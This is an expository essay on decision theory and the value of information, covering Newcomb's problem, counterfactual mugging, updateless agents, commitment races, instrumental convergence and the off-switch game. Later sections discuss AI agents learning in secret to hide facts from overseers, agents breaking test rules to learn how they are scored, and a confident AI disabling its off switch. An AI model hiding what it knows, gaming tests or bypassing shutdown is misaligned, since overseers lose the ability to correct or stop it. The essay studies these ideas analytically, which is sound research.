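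Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Causal decision theory recommends the act that does most to bring about a good result. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write both theories in the same form. Let $K$ stand for the circumstances that the agent's act cannot affect, such as whether the closed box is full. In a simplified version, the evidential value $V$ and the causal value $U$ of an act $A$ are

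$$V(A)=\sum_K P(K\mid A)\,u(A,K), \qquad U(A)=\sum_K P(K)\,u(A,K).$$

By the evidential formula, taking one box is worth 99% of $1,000,000, or $990,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 plus 1% of $1,000,000, or $11,000. By the causal formula, taking both is always worth $1,000 more, because the contents are already settled. The formulas would give different answers even with a much less accurate predictor, since one box has the higher evidential value whenever she is right more than 50.05% of the time.

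People who take one box usually end up richer, and their defenders treat this as evidence that they choose well. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* gives the usual causal reply, using an example in which an observer puts $1 million in the closed box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people happen to take one box, they will get rich, but only because the million was there, and they would have got another $1,000 by taking both boxes.

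### Paying not to look in the box

If the agent can look inside the closed box before choosing, both theories tell it to take both boxes, whether it sees the million or nothing. An evidential agent knows it would do this, so it treats looking as evidence that the predictor left the box empty.

| What the agent does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Takes one box without looking | $990,000 |
| Looks and takes both, as the predictor probably foresaw | $11,000 |
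| Looks and takes both, when she based her prediction on its not looking | $991,000 |

The evidential agent would therefore pay up to $979,000 not to look. Wells assumes a predictor that is right 90% of the time and puts the figure at $799,000. A causal agent has no reason to pay, because it will take both boxes anyway.

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* uses a similar case to show how Good's formula goes wrong. An agent that expects to take one box without looking inside is 99% sure that the closed box is full. The formula uses the same probability to calculate the value of looking first, which gives $991,000. But if the agent supposes that it will look, it should think the box is almost certainly empty.

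An agent that pays a small fee ends up much richer on average than a causal agent, though paying may seem absurd. Wells therefore designs a case in which the predictor cannot favour anyone. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying is plainly foolish because it doesn't change what is in the box.

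A predictor who knows what is in the box then sets a light. She turns it on if the box contains the cheque and she expects the agent to take it free, and off if the box contains the bill and she expects the agent to pay. Otherwise she tosses a coin. The agent can look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it. With a perfect predictor, the evidential values after looking are as follows.

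| Light | Take the box free | Buy the box |
|---|---|---|
| On | $2,667 | $3,000 |
| Off | −$4,000 | −$3,667 |

The evidential agent would buy the box whatever the light shows. Before looking, it expects buying the box to lose $2,000 on average and taking it for free to gain $1,000. So it pays the $2,000 fee and takes the box for free, for an average net loss of $1,000. A causal agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000.

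Wells considers this a sound argument against evidential theory, because the coin gives everyone the same chance of a cheque. A defender could reply that the evidential agent loses only because it cannot bind itself in advance to take the box free. Wells answers that the causal agent cannot bind itself either, and still does better. This seems a good answer to someone who must choose between the two theories, but it doesn't show that binding is useless, since an evidential agent that could bind itself would look at the light and make the same $1,000.

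In both of Wells's cases, the evidential agent pays to stop itself from making a choice it now disapproves of. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a prisoner, John, who pays, but not to prevent a later choice. His captors have secretly tossed a coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and otherwise flashes green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light flash red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory of the round, and he is certain that he will choose the same way each time.

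If John doesn't pay, seeing red means a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, he may be in the second round and seeing a red light he rigged himself, so red is weaker evidence of tails. Evidential theory tells him to pay, although his dollar cannot change the coin. Isaacs and Levinstein take this as proof of David Lewis's charge that the theory "commends the ostrich as rational". They acknowledge that their argument depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in, which is disputed. On one rival view, paying would not improve his outlook.

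### When causal theory also refuses to look

Patrick Maher showed in 1990 that an agent following causal theory can also reject free evidence if its decision to look is a symptom of something it cares about. *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz 2023) gives a simplified version of his example. A psychologist, Professor Finkelstein, has put one coin in a black box and another in a white box. The agent can bet that the coin in the black box shows heads, winning 50 cents if it does and losing $1 if it doesn't. The agent can look in the white box before deciding whether to bet.

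Suppose Finkelstein left the black box's coin heads up if he predicted that the agent would look in the white box, and tails up if he predicted that it would not. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely and believes that he is right 90% of the time. The white box's contents have no bearing on the bet, but once the agent has looked, it will be 90% sure of heads and will bet. By its present probabilities, heads is only 50% likely, and a bet on heads loses 25 cents on average. If it doesn't look, it won't bet and will lose nothing. According to causal theory, it should therefore not look. The same problem arises with the predictor in the first section who filled her boxes according to whether the agent would check for rain.

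Dziurosz-Serafinowicz replies that the agent should treat its own decision as evidence. He adds a requirement called ratifiability, which an act meets if no alternative has a higher causal value once the agent supposes it has decided on that act. An agent that supposes it will look is 90% sure of heads. Looking and then betting is worth 35 cents, and not looking is worth nothing, so looking is ratifiable.

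He proves that looking at free evidence always passes, under some assumptions about how the agent learns. The proof is essentially Good's, but starts from the probabilities the agent would have after deciding to look.

This guarantee is weaker than Good's, because more than one act may pass the theory's test. If the agent supposes that it will not look, it is 90% sure of tails, and looking and then betting would lose 85 cents on average. Not looking therefore passes too, and the theory permits either. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz also offers a case where the agent must look, but its numbers are inconsistent. They imply that looking is evidence about the coin but not looking isn't, which is impossible if the agent has to do one or the other. With consistent numbers, the theory can still require looking if what the agent would see is informative enough. A more general worry, which he acknowledges,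 is that in some problems no act passes the test.

### Counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, an agent whose choice is evidence that the million is there can at least collect it. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which what the agent learns rules out any reward. A perfectly honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid Omega $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. The agent will never meet Omega again.

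Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$\tfrac12 \times \$10{,}000 - \tfrac12 \times \$100 = \$4{,}950.$$

But once the agent learns that the coin landed tails and updates on it, the $10,000 has a probability of zero and paying just costs $100. An agent that would refuse to pay after tails also gets nothing if the coin lands heads, because Omega can foresee the refusal.

| When the agent decides | Expected payoff |
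|---|---|
| Before it learns how the coin landed, with its answer binding | $4,950 |
| After it learns, as Omega expects | $0 |
| After it learns, when Omega thinks its answer already binds it | $5,000 |

Nesov points out that an agent that knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused to pay. His agent first hears of the game after the toss, when it is too late to sign one. A policy of paying is better on average than a policy of refusing if Omega guesses right more than 50.5% of the time.

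A reader of Nesov's post suggested a more ordinary version. Two lottery tickets are left, and one is worth $10,000. While you are out, your neighbour Bob spends $100 on one of them for you, and it loses. He asks for his money back. Most people would probably pay, but other readers noted that Bob is a friend who might do you another favour. Omega offers neither friendship nor future favours, so the intuition about Bob doesn't carry over directly.

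### Learning too much by thinking

Omega could also use a mathematical fact as its coin. Suppose it asks for the $100 if the trillionth digit of pi is odd, and pays $10,000 if the digit is even and the agent would have paid had it been odd. An agent that cannot work out the digit thinks the two equally likely and values the policy of paying at $4,950. An agent that has calculated that the digit is odd expects only to lose $100 by paying. Its calculation has had the same effect as seeing the coin, even though it has not observed anything in the world.

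More computing power can make an agent worse off. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is a modest computer program that can read the agent's code. It fills the closed box if it can establish, in the time it has, that the agent will take only that box. A simple agent that always takes only the closed box passes this check and gets $1,000,000.

A more powerful agent can run the predictor's whole program before choosing. It then knows what is in the closed box, so it takes both boxes. The predictor doesn't have time to repeat all of the agent's reasoning, but it can easily work out that such an agent takes both boxes whatever it learns. It therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent had gained its extra computing power after the predictor had checked its older program, the agent would get $1,001,000.

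The powerful agent could try to act like the simple one by deciding to take one box early in its thinking, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning. It would then have to stick to that decision after working out what was in the box. Whether it deserves blame for failing to do so depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor leaves the box empty whatever the agent's code, it isn't predicting anything, and taking both boxes is clearly right. The problem is harder if the predictor would have filled the box for an agent that decided early.

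Information can also harm an agent by making a forecast of its behaviour false. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a psychologist who knows which of two boxes the agent would pick if it had no reason to prefer either, and who has put $1 in that box. A friend offers the agent a note that identifies the box with the dollar correctly 90% of the time. The agent is sure to get the dollar without the note, but if it reads the note, it will take the box named there and expect only 90 cents.

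The psychologist doesn't know about the note, so the harm here comes from learning in secret. The informed agent cannot copy its uninformed self, as Good's proof requires, because it doesn't know which box it would have picked without the note. If it did, it would already know where the dollar was and wouldn't need the note.

No prediction of a definite act can be true of an agent who reads it and always does the opposite. Suppose an agent looks into Newcomb's closed box, then takes both boxes if it sees the million and only the closed box if it sees nothing. The predictor will be wrong whether or not she puts the million in the box.

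A probabilistic forecast may avoid this. Suppose Kira drives to work over a bridge on 80% of days if she hasn't read a forecast. If she reads that she will take the bridge with probability $p$, she takes it with probability $0.9 - 0.8p$. A forecast of 80% is therefore accurate only if she doesn't read it, since reading it makes her take the bridge just 26% of the time. If she reads a forecast of 50%, she takes the bridge 50% of the time, so the forecast is accurate. In general, some forecast will be accurate after the reader sees it whenever small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the reader's behaviour.

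### Keeping to the best policy whatever one learns

These losses have suggested a cure that doesn't require ignorance. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything, whatever it later observes. A policy $\pi$ states what to do after each possible signal, and the agent chooses the one with the highest value of

$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(\pi,s),$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability it gave to state $s$ at the start. The payoff depends on the whole policy, because a predictor may respond to what the agent would have done after a signal that never arrived.

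The updateless agent pays Omega the $100. It also looks into Newcomb's closed box for free and takes only that box whatever it sees. The predictor can foresee this, so the agent's expected payoff is $990,000, the same as if it hadn't looked. The powerful agent can likewise run its predictor's program and still take one box.

An updateless agent can use what it learns. For example, it can check the forecast and follow a policy of carrying an umbrella when rain is forecast. Like Ye's agent that keeps to its original plan, it never expects a signal to make it worse off. This holds only if others respond to its policy and not to whether it looks. The predictor who asks whether the agent will check for rain offers more to an agent that won't, so even an updateless agent should not look.

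Many of the earlier losses would disappear if people could follow such policies openly. Ana could share her harvest whatever the flood forecast said. Farah could sell her car for 62.5 even after learning it was worth 90. The shop clerk could keep the safe shut under any threat, so nobody would gain by threatening her. But Ben, Goran and the robbers would need to see that the policy was fixed, and people can rarely prove this. A predictor who can read an agent's program may be able to check the policy directly.

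Isaacs and Levinstein mention two related theories. In Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, an agent does roughly what it would have wanted to bind itself to do at the start of its life, before anyone made a prediction. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky, Soares and Levinstein have defended, treats the agent as choosing what its decision procedure outputs wherever it runs, including in the predictor's forecast. Both theories recommend taking one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem, but not because doing so would be good news, which is evidential theory's reason.

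Critics object to what an updateless agent does when its policy turns out badly. One time in a hundred, it opens Newcomb's closed box, finds it empty, and takes it anyway, leaving the $1,000 behind. Wells calls this insane. A reader of Nesov's post defends it by arguing that if you want to be someone who pays when Omega asks, you have to pay when Omega asks. The two sides disagree about whether a rational agent should choose the best act available now or carry out the policy that was best in advance. If Omega's prediction really depends on the policy, carrying out the policy gives better results on average, but a critic can accept this and still deny that it makes paying after tails rational.

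How well updatelessness works also depends on the agent's prior. Another reader of Nesov's post imagines a rival predictor, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to agents that would refuse to pay Omega. If the agent initially expects to meet No-mega with probability $q$ and Omega otherwise, paying is worth $4,950(1-q)$ and refusing is worth $10,000q$, so refusing is better if $q$ is more than about 33%. An updateless agent with such a prior would keep refusing even after it had met Omega and knew that No-mega was not involved. Its policy prevents later facts from harming it, but also prevents it from using them to correct a bad prior.

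### Races to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents that care only about the future consequences of their acts may commit to policies before they have thought enough. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and will usually give in to a credible threat itself. If two of them meet, each wants to make a commitment that the other has to respond to. An agent loses the race if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of which commitment comes first in time.

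With the payoffs from Carla and Dev's game of Chicken, an agent that waits and responds to what the other does can count on a payoff of 1. If it commits to going straight, it gets 4 if the other is still free to respond and 0 if the other has already committed. Committing therefore has the higher expected payoff if the agent thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the other is still free. If both agents think so, both commit and get 0.

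Thinking harder may not help, because an agent that deduces that the other has made a commitment would have to give way, just as if it had seen the commitment being made. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it understands the other. Updateless agents can have this problem too, since adopting an updateless policy amounts to making many commitments at once.

Kokotajlo also describes a conflict between two AI systems that both mean to be fair. Early on, each commits to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. Suppose they later have to divide 100 units of energy, and the first can use at most 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could use, which is 33.3 for the first and 66.7 for the second. If the first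 system follows Nash and the second follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, their demands add up to 116.7, and each is already committed to punishing the other for demanding too much.

One objection is that intelligent agents would see this coming and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that going first is an advantage, so they have an incentive to commit before they are wise enough to choose well. A second objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. He replies that an AI system might be able to commit itself just by altering its code, and might have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. He adds that people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where no authority can stop them.

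He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, and the argument rests on invented cases. He offers one piece of personal evidence against committing early. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

### Whether an agent can both learn and stay firm

Learning helps an agent only if it can change what the agent does, but to stay firm, the agent must not let some facts change its actions. Learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use doesn't solve this problem, because others can exploit a decision that depends on what the agent has learned. To prevent that, the agent has to decide in advance, when it still knows too little to judge which facts will be safe to act on.

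A defender of updateless choice can fairly answer that this gives the agent no reason to avoid information, since it can learn that another driver has committed to going straight and still follow its policy. But that policy is based on the agent's early, uninformed beliefs, so part of its behaviour is the same as if it had stayed ignorant. This does little harm when the agent knows exactly which game it will face, as with Omega, but it could do a great deal of harm in a world full of unfamiliar agents.

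An agent could lose less by updating on the results of its own calculations but not on its observations. It would then never have a reason to stop thinking. However, it would refuse Omega if it had calculated the digit of pi, and an opponent that committed before thinking could still exploit it. The agent could also make commitments that expire, so that it could occasionally revise its policy based on what it had learned. Early mistakes would then do less damage, but an opponent might wait for the commitments to expire.

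An agent can also make it unprofitable for others to commit early. Suppose an agent in Chicken first offers to swerve if the other driver will, which would give each of them 3. If it finds that the other driver has instead committed to going straight, it also goes straight with a probability slightly above one quarter. The other driver then expects less than 3 and would have done better to accept the offer. The agent expects slightly less than 0.75, instead of the 1 it would get by always swerving. This deters an opponent that can foresee the response, but it doesn't help against one that committed without considering how the agent would respond, or when the two disagree about which offer is fair.

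Work on the problem has continued. A forum post from April 2025 that links to Kokotajlo's essay is titled *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI (artificial superintelligence) can easily solve*. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization, published an agenda for research on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave nobody worse off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. For example, two agents might agree to each accept a small loss instead of fighting if their demands clash, while still demanding exactly what they would have demanded without the agreement. Keeping their demands the same is hard, because once a clash does less harm, both have a reason to demand more.

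## Does the case for information-seeking as a common goal of advanced agents survive?

An agent in a commitment race has a reason to act before it learns more. But according to a widely discussed argument about advanced AI, capable agents will gather information whatever their final goals are. This argument is part of the instrumental convergence thesis, the view that some means are useful for so many goals that almost any intelligent agent will pursue them.

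Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems are likely to have "basic drives", tendencies they will show unless someone deliberately counteracts them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) described the idea in terms of convergent instrumental goals, which, if attained, would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better technology, more resources and cognitive enhancement. He argues that better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, and that for similar reasons "agents will tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information".

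Bostrom says "many kinds", not all. An agent with a reliable adviser may need little knowledge of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. Bostrom also says that an agent might prefer to know less because of commitments or the signals its knowledge would send. In a footnote, he explains that the value of information is never negative in the usual model, but that the model makes assumptions that often fail in the real world, including "that agents are not transparent to other agents".

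### The argument from Good's theorem

The case for information-seeking has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, whatever its goal.
2. Advanced agents meet the conditions of the theorem that proves this.
3. Advanced agents choose whatever has the highest expected utility.
4. Therefore, advanced agents with very different goals will gather information.

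The conclusion also holds only if some of the information is useful, since an agent has no reason to collect facts that could never change what it does.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalizes the argument. He describes an agent's situation by the set of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. One set gives the agent more power than another if it contains everything in the other and something more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger set than the smaller one. Free information can add lotteries but never removes any, because the agent can ignore what it learns, so gathering information counts as a convergent goal.

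In the envelope example from the first section, an agent can enter a draw that pays 10 or 0 with equal chances, or go to work for a sure 4. A friend who is never wrong can tell the agent what the draw will pay, which adds the option of an even chance of 10 or 4. Suppose the agent's goals are random, so it is equally likely to rank the three amounts in any order. The friend's report helps only if the agent ranks 4 in the middle, which happens one time in three. Otherwise the agent does the same thing whatever he says. The report makes none of these agents worse off.

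The result changes if the sponsor sees the agent learn the number and cuts the prize to 3. The agent can no longer get an even chance of 10 or 0, so the lotteries now available to it don't include all the old ones. Tarsney's argument avoids this by assuming that the average result of each act stays the same after the agent learns something.

Suppose the agent's values for the four amounts (10, 4, 3 and 0) are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. Openly learning what is in the envelope then makes the agent better off 44% of the time, worse off 26% of the time, and no different the rest of the time. Information therefore helps more of these agents than it harms, but the premise that it never harms an agent is false.

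Random goals probably make the danger look smaller than it is. Some of these agents prefer a prize of 3 to a prize of 10, so they benefit when the sponsor cuts the prize. A real opponent often knows roughly what the agent wants and chooses her reaction accordingly.

### How common the exceptions are

Some exceptions depend on the agent's goal. An agent that wants paperclips, and values each new one as much as the last, loses nothing when public news makes insurance impossible. A risk-averse agent can still sign insurance contracts before the news arrives, and a faster agent may find this easier.

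The loss of commitment and the fear of informed traders depend much more on the environment. They can affect almost any goal that requires dealing with others who want something different and can tell what the agent knows. Greater ability might help an agent commit itself. Bostrom suggests that an agent could make honouring its past commitments one of its final goals and let others verify this change. It could then safely learn what others were doing, just as Carla could safely watch Dev once her steering wheel was locked.

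A more capable agent should also do itself less harm by misusing what it learns. A better reasoner makes fewer mistakes in updating, though Neth's argument still applies if it has any doubt about itself. It may also be better at keeping its goals stable, and Tarsney assumes it is certain to do so. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, mostly criticizes the convergence thesis but agrees that agents with random desires will tend to preserve those desires in many simple decisions.

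An agent can be intelligent without meeting the theorem's conditions. Bostrom points out that an agent has no general reason to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs, especially if it never expects to meet a bookmaker who could exploit them. Some writers argue that training or competition will turn capable agents into expected utility maximizers, because agents that don't maximize expected utility accept combinations of bets that are sure to lose. Tarsney is sceptical of this argument. So a very capable agent might still refuse free information if it handles uncertainty like Jonas, who pays not to hear whether the marble and coin match.

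Exceptions that involve prediction are rare in human life, since few people can foresee a stranger's choice with 99% accuracy. They may be more common for AI agents, because developers can copy an agent's program and run it many times. An agent that can follow a fixed policy avoids most of this problem. Being more capable in other ways doesn't remove it, because the problem gets worse as predictors improve.

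### Reasons to learn in secret

In many of these cases, the agent is best off learning a fact in secret, second best off not knowing it, and worst off if others know it has learned it. If others react only when they discover that the agent has learned the fact, the agent should still learn it whenever discovery is unlikely enough.

| Information | Agent does not know | Others know that it knows | Agent knows in secret | Learning pays if the chance of discovery is below |
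|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's flood forecast | 7.07 | 5 | 8.54 | 41% |
| Carla's view of Dev's move | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 33% |
| The value of Farah's car | 62.5 | 50 | 69.5 | 36% |
| The combination to the clerk's safe | 0 | −490 | 10 | 2% |
| The contents of Newcomb's closed box | $990,000 | $11,000 | $991,000 | 0.1% |

In the first three cases, a fairly discreet agent would learn the fact anyway. This is a good defence of the convergence thesis, because an agent that would lose by learning openly still wants the information, and has a reason to hide what it learns or to find a way of committing itself. For an overseer, the agent's wish to hide the fact may be worse than open learning. The defence is much weaker for the safe and for Newcomb's problem, where even a small chance of discovery outweighs the gain.

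Others may also suspect that an agent is informed without finding any evidence of it. If Ben thinks Ana can get a forecast whenever she likes, he will refuse to share even if she hasn't heard one. She then gains nothing by staying ignorant and may as well listen. A very capable agent could often be in this position, because few people would believe that it didn't know something it could easily find out.

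An agent therefore has a strategic reason to stay ignorant only if others can tell whether it has learned the fact and it can't bind its later choices in some other way. A politician with a blind trust is a reasonable example. Someone negotiating by email usually has no such reason, because the other side can't tell what she has read.

### Agents that others can inspect

AI agents may be more like the politician. If someone can read an agent's program and the record of what it has seen, the agent can't learn a fact without that person finding out. It can also prove that it hasn't learned the fact, which is hard for a person to do. Bostrom's footnote warns about agents like these, and they are the best counterexample to the point about secret learning.

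Gallow gives an example in which such an agent pays to avoid learning a fact it could learn for free. Sia is a superintelligent agent that wants only paperclips. People who never predict wrongly analysed her program to predict whether she would later hand one paperclip back to them. If they predicted that she would, they gave her 100 paperclips in advance. They will tell her their prediction unless she pays them 90 paperclips.

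This is a version of Newcomb's problem. If they tell Sia, she has no reason to hand back a paperclip, and she ends up with nothing because they foresaw this. If she pays them to keep quiet and follows evidential decision theory, she hands one back and has 9 left.

But Sia would do better still if she could choose a plan at the start and stick to it. She could let them tell her the prediction, hand back one paperclip whatever they said, and keep 99. Gallow calls an agent that does this "resolute", and notes that an ordinary agent that can bind its future self behaves the same way. The people who read her program could verify that she would follow the plan. Inspection stops an agent from learning in secret, but it can also make the agent's commitments believable. An agent that others can read has a reason to stay ignorant only if it can't commit.

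Whether AI agents can commit will depend partly on their developers. An agent may be unable to bind itself if it can't change its own program, but if it can, it might undo the commitment later. A developer may also be able to read everything its agent has seen, while a company negotiating with the agent sees only its messages. The agent could then hide information from the company but not from the developer, so the same fact could be safe to learn in one relationship and harmful in the other.

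All these problems disappear for an agent that has no serious rivals and nobody can resist. Bostrom expects an agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly if it could become the first superintelligence and has fairly unlimited goals. Tarsney similarly finds that convergence arguments are more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and perhaps only a little predictive for agents in a world with many comparable powers. The case for information-seeking is therefore strongest for an agent that has already escaped other people's control, and weaker for one that still depends on their trust.

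### Whether random goals favour learning

In his main criticism, Gallow asks what an agent, Sia, would choose if her desires were random. Her desires can be about the whole history of the world, so she may care about how she gets a result as well as the result itself, and she may dislike knowing the future. In any one-off choice between two acts, random desires are then equally likely to favour either one. This criticism does not depend on anyone predicting or inspecting her.

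Gallow does find that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, keep her desires unchanged, or allow her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement, and suggests that enhancement might leave more to chance because Sia can't foresee what she will choose once she is smarter.

His bias towards later choices still gives some support to information-seeking. Without the friend's report, an agent in the envelope example has two plans, to enter or to work. With the report it has four, because it can choose separately after "even" and after "odd". There are eight possible histories, depending on whether the agent listens, what the number is and what the agent does. If Sia's desires for these histories are independent and come from the same normal distribution, she listens to a perfectly reliable friend about 58% of the time.

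This is a much weaker result than Tarsney's, in which no agent would lose by listening. The results differ because Tarsney's agents care only about the prize or the wage, while Sia also cares about whether she listened. Tarsney acknowledges that an agent might have such preferences. He suggests that, if we know nothing about what an agent wants, it is as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it. As in the envelope example, such preferences would then make agents harder to predict without cancelling the overall tendency.

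A reader of *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft of Gallow's paper, objected that comparing one complete plan with another doesn't tell us what an agent will do first. To predict that, we need to know how many of the best plans share a first step. Suppose an agent will make a million small changes to the world, and can first improve its technology so that each later change is ten times as large. Any particular plan that begins with this improvement may be as likely to beat a particular plan without it as to lose to it, but almost all the best plans could begin with the improvement.

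Gallow replied that two biases compete. More plans may begin with a step that brings power, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he did not know which effect would be larger. The reader answered that one can design the example so that neither bias applies and the improvement is still an advantage. This objection seems good, and it also applies to information, since learning is often a first step that makes many later plans work better. In the envelope example, the plans that begin with listening leave no more to chance than the others.

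Another reader thought random goals were an arbitrary choice, because the distribution that matters is the one that training produces. This is a problem for both sides, since Tarsney gives no argument that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and Gallow assumes it only to see what follows. If training reliably produced agents that were willing to remain ignorant of certain facts, a theorem about random goals would not show otherwise.

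### How much information is worth pursuing

Gallow also distinguishes what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values his time more than the money. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible might check whether the shop is open, but it wouldn't study chemistry first, because that would delay the milk.

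Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that if promoting a goal means making success more likely, it has to mean more likely than under a particular alternative. Having a million dollars makes someone more likely to be able to buy a stick of gum than having no money does, but no more likely than having one dollar. So even if almost every agent has a reason to acquire vast resources instead of none, it doesn't follow that almost every agent has a reason to acquire them instead of a moderate amount.

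Sharadin is writing about physical resources, but the same point limits the case for gathering information. Someone who wants gum has a reason to find out where the shop is, but probably not to read everything ever written about gum. His objection is weaker against Good's theorem, which already compares two particular options, receiving a free signal and declining it. Sharadin notes that philosophers have similarly explained why people should follow the evidence by arguing that doing so helps with almost any goal.

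Sharadin considers another account, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the one the agent wants. Learning the shop's address doesn't make the world more like one in which the agent has gum, so on this account it wouldn't promote the agent's goal. That seems a reason not to rely on this account alone when judging the value of information. Sharadin notes that its defenders usually combine it with one based on probability.

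Some goals have no natural stopping point. An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could keep looking for better methods indefinitely. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. He adds that pursuing much more of something is usually harder than pursuing a little more, and may go wrong in worse ways. An agent calculating pi might spend so long looking for a better method that it would have produced more digits with the old one.

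Tarsney accepts that information is almost never free, but argues that results about free information are still a useful guide. An agent that gains from a larger set of options will also accept some loss or risk to get it. This supports the prediction that agents will seek useful information when the loss or risk is small enough. Agents with different goals will often want different facts, though many might want to know how people will respond to them or whether someone plans to switch them off.

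### Evidence from AI systems

Philosophical arguments can't settle how strongly real systems seek information. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) credits Gallow with showing that the wider argument about AI agents seeking power needs more substantial assumptions about what those agents are like, and suggests that technical details of how people build them may matter a great deal. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also think the exact force of convergence arguments is an open question. Gallow calls for empirical research into what future systems are likely to want, if they want anything.

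Such research would have to compare agents with different goals. If several AI agents taking the same test broke its rules to find out how it scored them, that would fit the prediction that agents will seek useful facts. But they might all have the same use for this fact, so the incident would be weak evidence about agents with different goals.

A more direct experiment would give agents a range of unrelated tasks and offer each one a fact that could help it. In some trials, another party would see whether the agent had looked and could use this against it. In others, the agent could look in private. If agents with many different tasks looked in private but declined when observed, they would be seeking information strategically. If they looked just as often in both conditions, they might value the information enough to accept the loss, or they might not have understood how the other party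 would respond. Asking them to predict that response before they chose could help tell these explanations apart.

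## Uncertainty as a reason to accept shutdown

If advanced agents value information, designers may be able to use this to keep them under control. Suppose an AI system wants to do what a person would like but isn't sure what that is. If the person decides to switch it off, the system learns something about what she wants, so it has a reason to leave the switch working. An AI system that was sure of its goal would usually have no such reason, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out, it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off.

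### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and an AI that is considering an action. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to the person. Deference means telling her its plan and waiting for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

The action gives the person utility $U$, and switching the AI off gives her 0. The AI's sole aim is to maximize her utility, but only she knows $U$. This is a simple assistance game, in which a human and an AI share a payoff that depends on preferences only the human knows.

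In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) retells Russell's example of an AI assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking immediately has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, Alice has a 60% chance of approving, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise Rob does nothing and she gets 0, so asking has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

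The difference of 8 is the value of the information in Alice's answer, as in Good's theorem. Rob has no reason to resist being stopped, because Alice stops it only when the booking would make her worse off.

In general, if the person allows every action that benefits her and stops every action that harms her, the AI's gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \min\{\,P(U>0)\,E[U \mid U>0],\;\; P(U<0)\,E[-U \mid U<0]\,\}.$$

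The first amount is how much waiting adds compared with switching off, and the second is how much it adds compared with acting at once. In the hotel example, the amounts are 18 and 8. Rob's best alternative to waiting is to book, so it gains 8 by waiting. Neither amount can be negative, and both are positive if the AI thinks the action could either help or harm.

This argument works only if Alice's choice depends on what the hotel is worth to her. If lightning had a 40% chance of disabling Rob before it could book, regardless of what the hotel was worth, waiting would be worth only 6, so Rob would do better to book at once. An AI that saw a person's interruptions as random would have the same reason to bypass her off switch.

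### Why the reason weakens as the AI becomes sure

Suppose Rob is more confident and thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking immediately is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5. Rob still gains by asking, but only 0.5. If Rob were certain that Alice would like the hotel, it would gain nothing by asking.

Rob might also learn what Alice wants by studying her past bookings. If it found out exactly what the hotel was worth to her, it could expect 18 in the first example without asking. It wouldn't matter whether she knew this, because they want the same thing. But Rob would no longer have a reason to wait for her answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the off switch is the AI's only source of information about the person's preferences. An AI with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide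 for itself. Alice would lose nothing if Rob had learned her preferences correctly, but she couldn't stop it if it was confident and wrong.

People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, since the car knows what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving. An AI that is certain of what a person wants gains nothing by waiting for her decision, and loses if she might choose wrongly.

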